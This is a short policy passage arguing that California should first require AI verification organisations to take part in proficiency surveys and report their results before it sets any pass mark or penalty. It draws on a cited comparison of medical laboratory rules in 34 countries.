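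Regulators should be careful about attaching penalties to a first survey. Buchta and colleagues list the rules for medical laboratories in 34 countries. Only six let a laboratory's participation or performance directly affect its payments or its permission to carry out tests. An AI evaluator that could lose its status over one bad result would have a strong reason to assign its best staff to the survey, or not to take part. California could instead make verification organisations take part and explain their results in the annual reports the law already requires, and set a pass mark only after several rounds.
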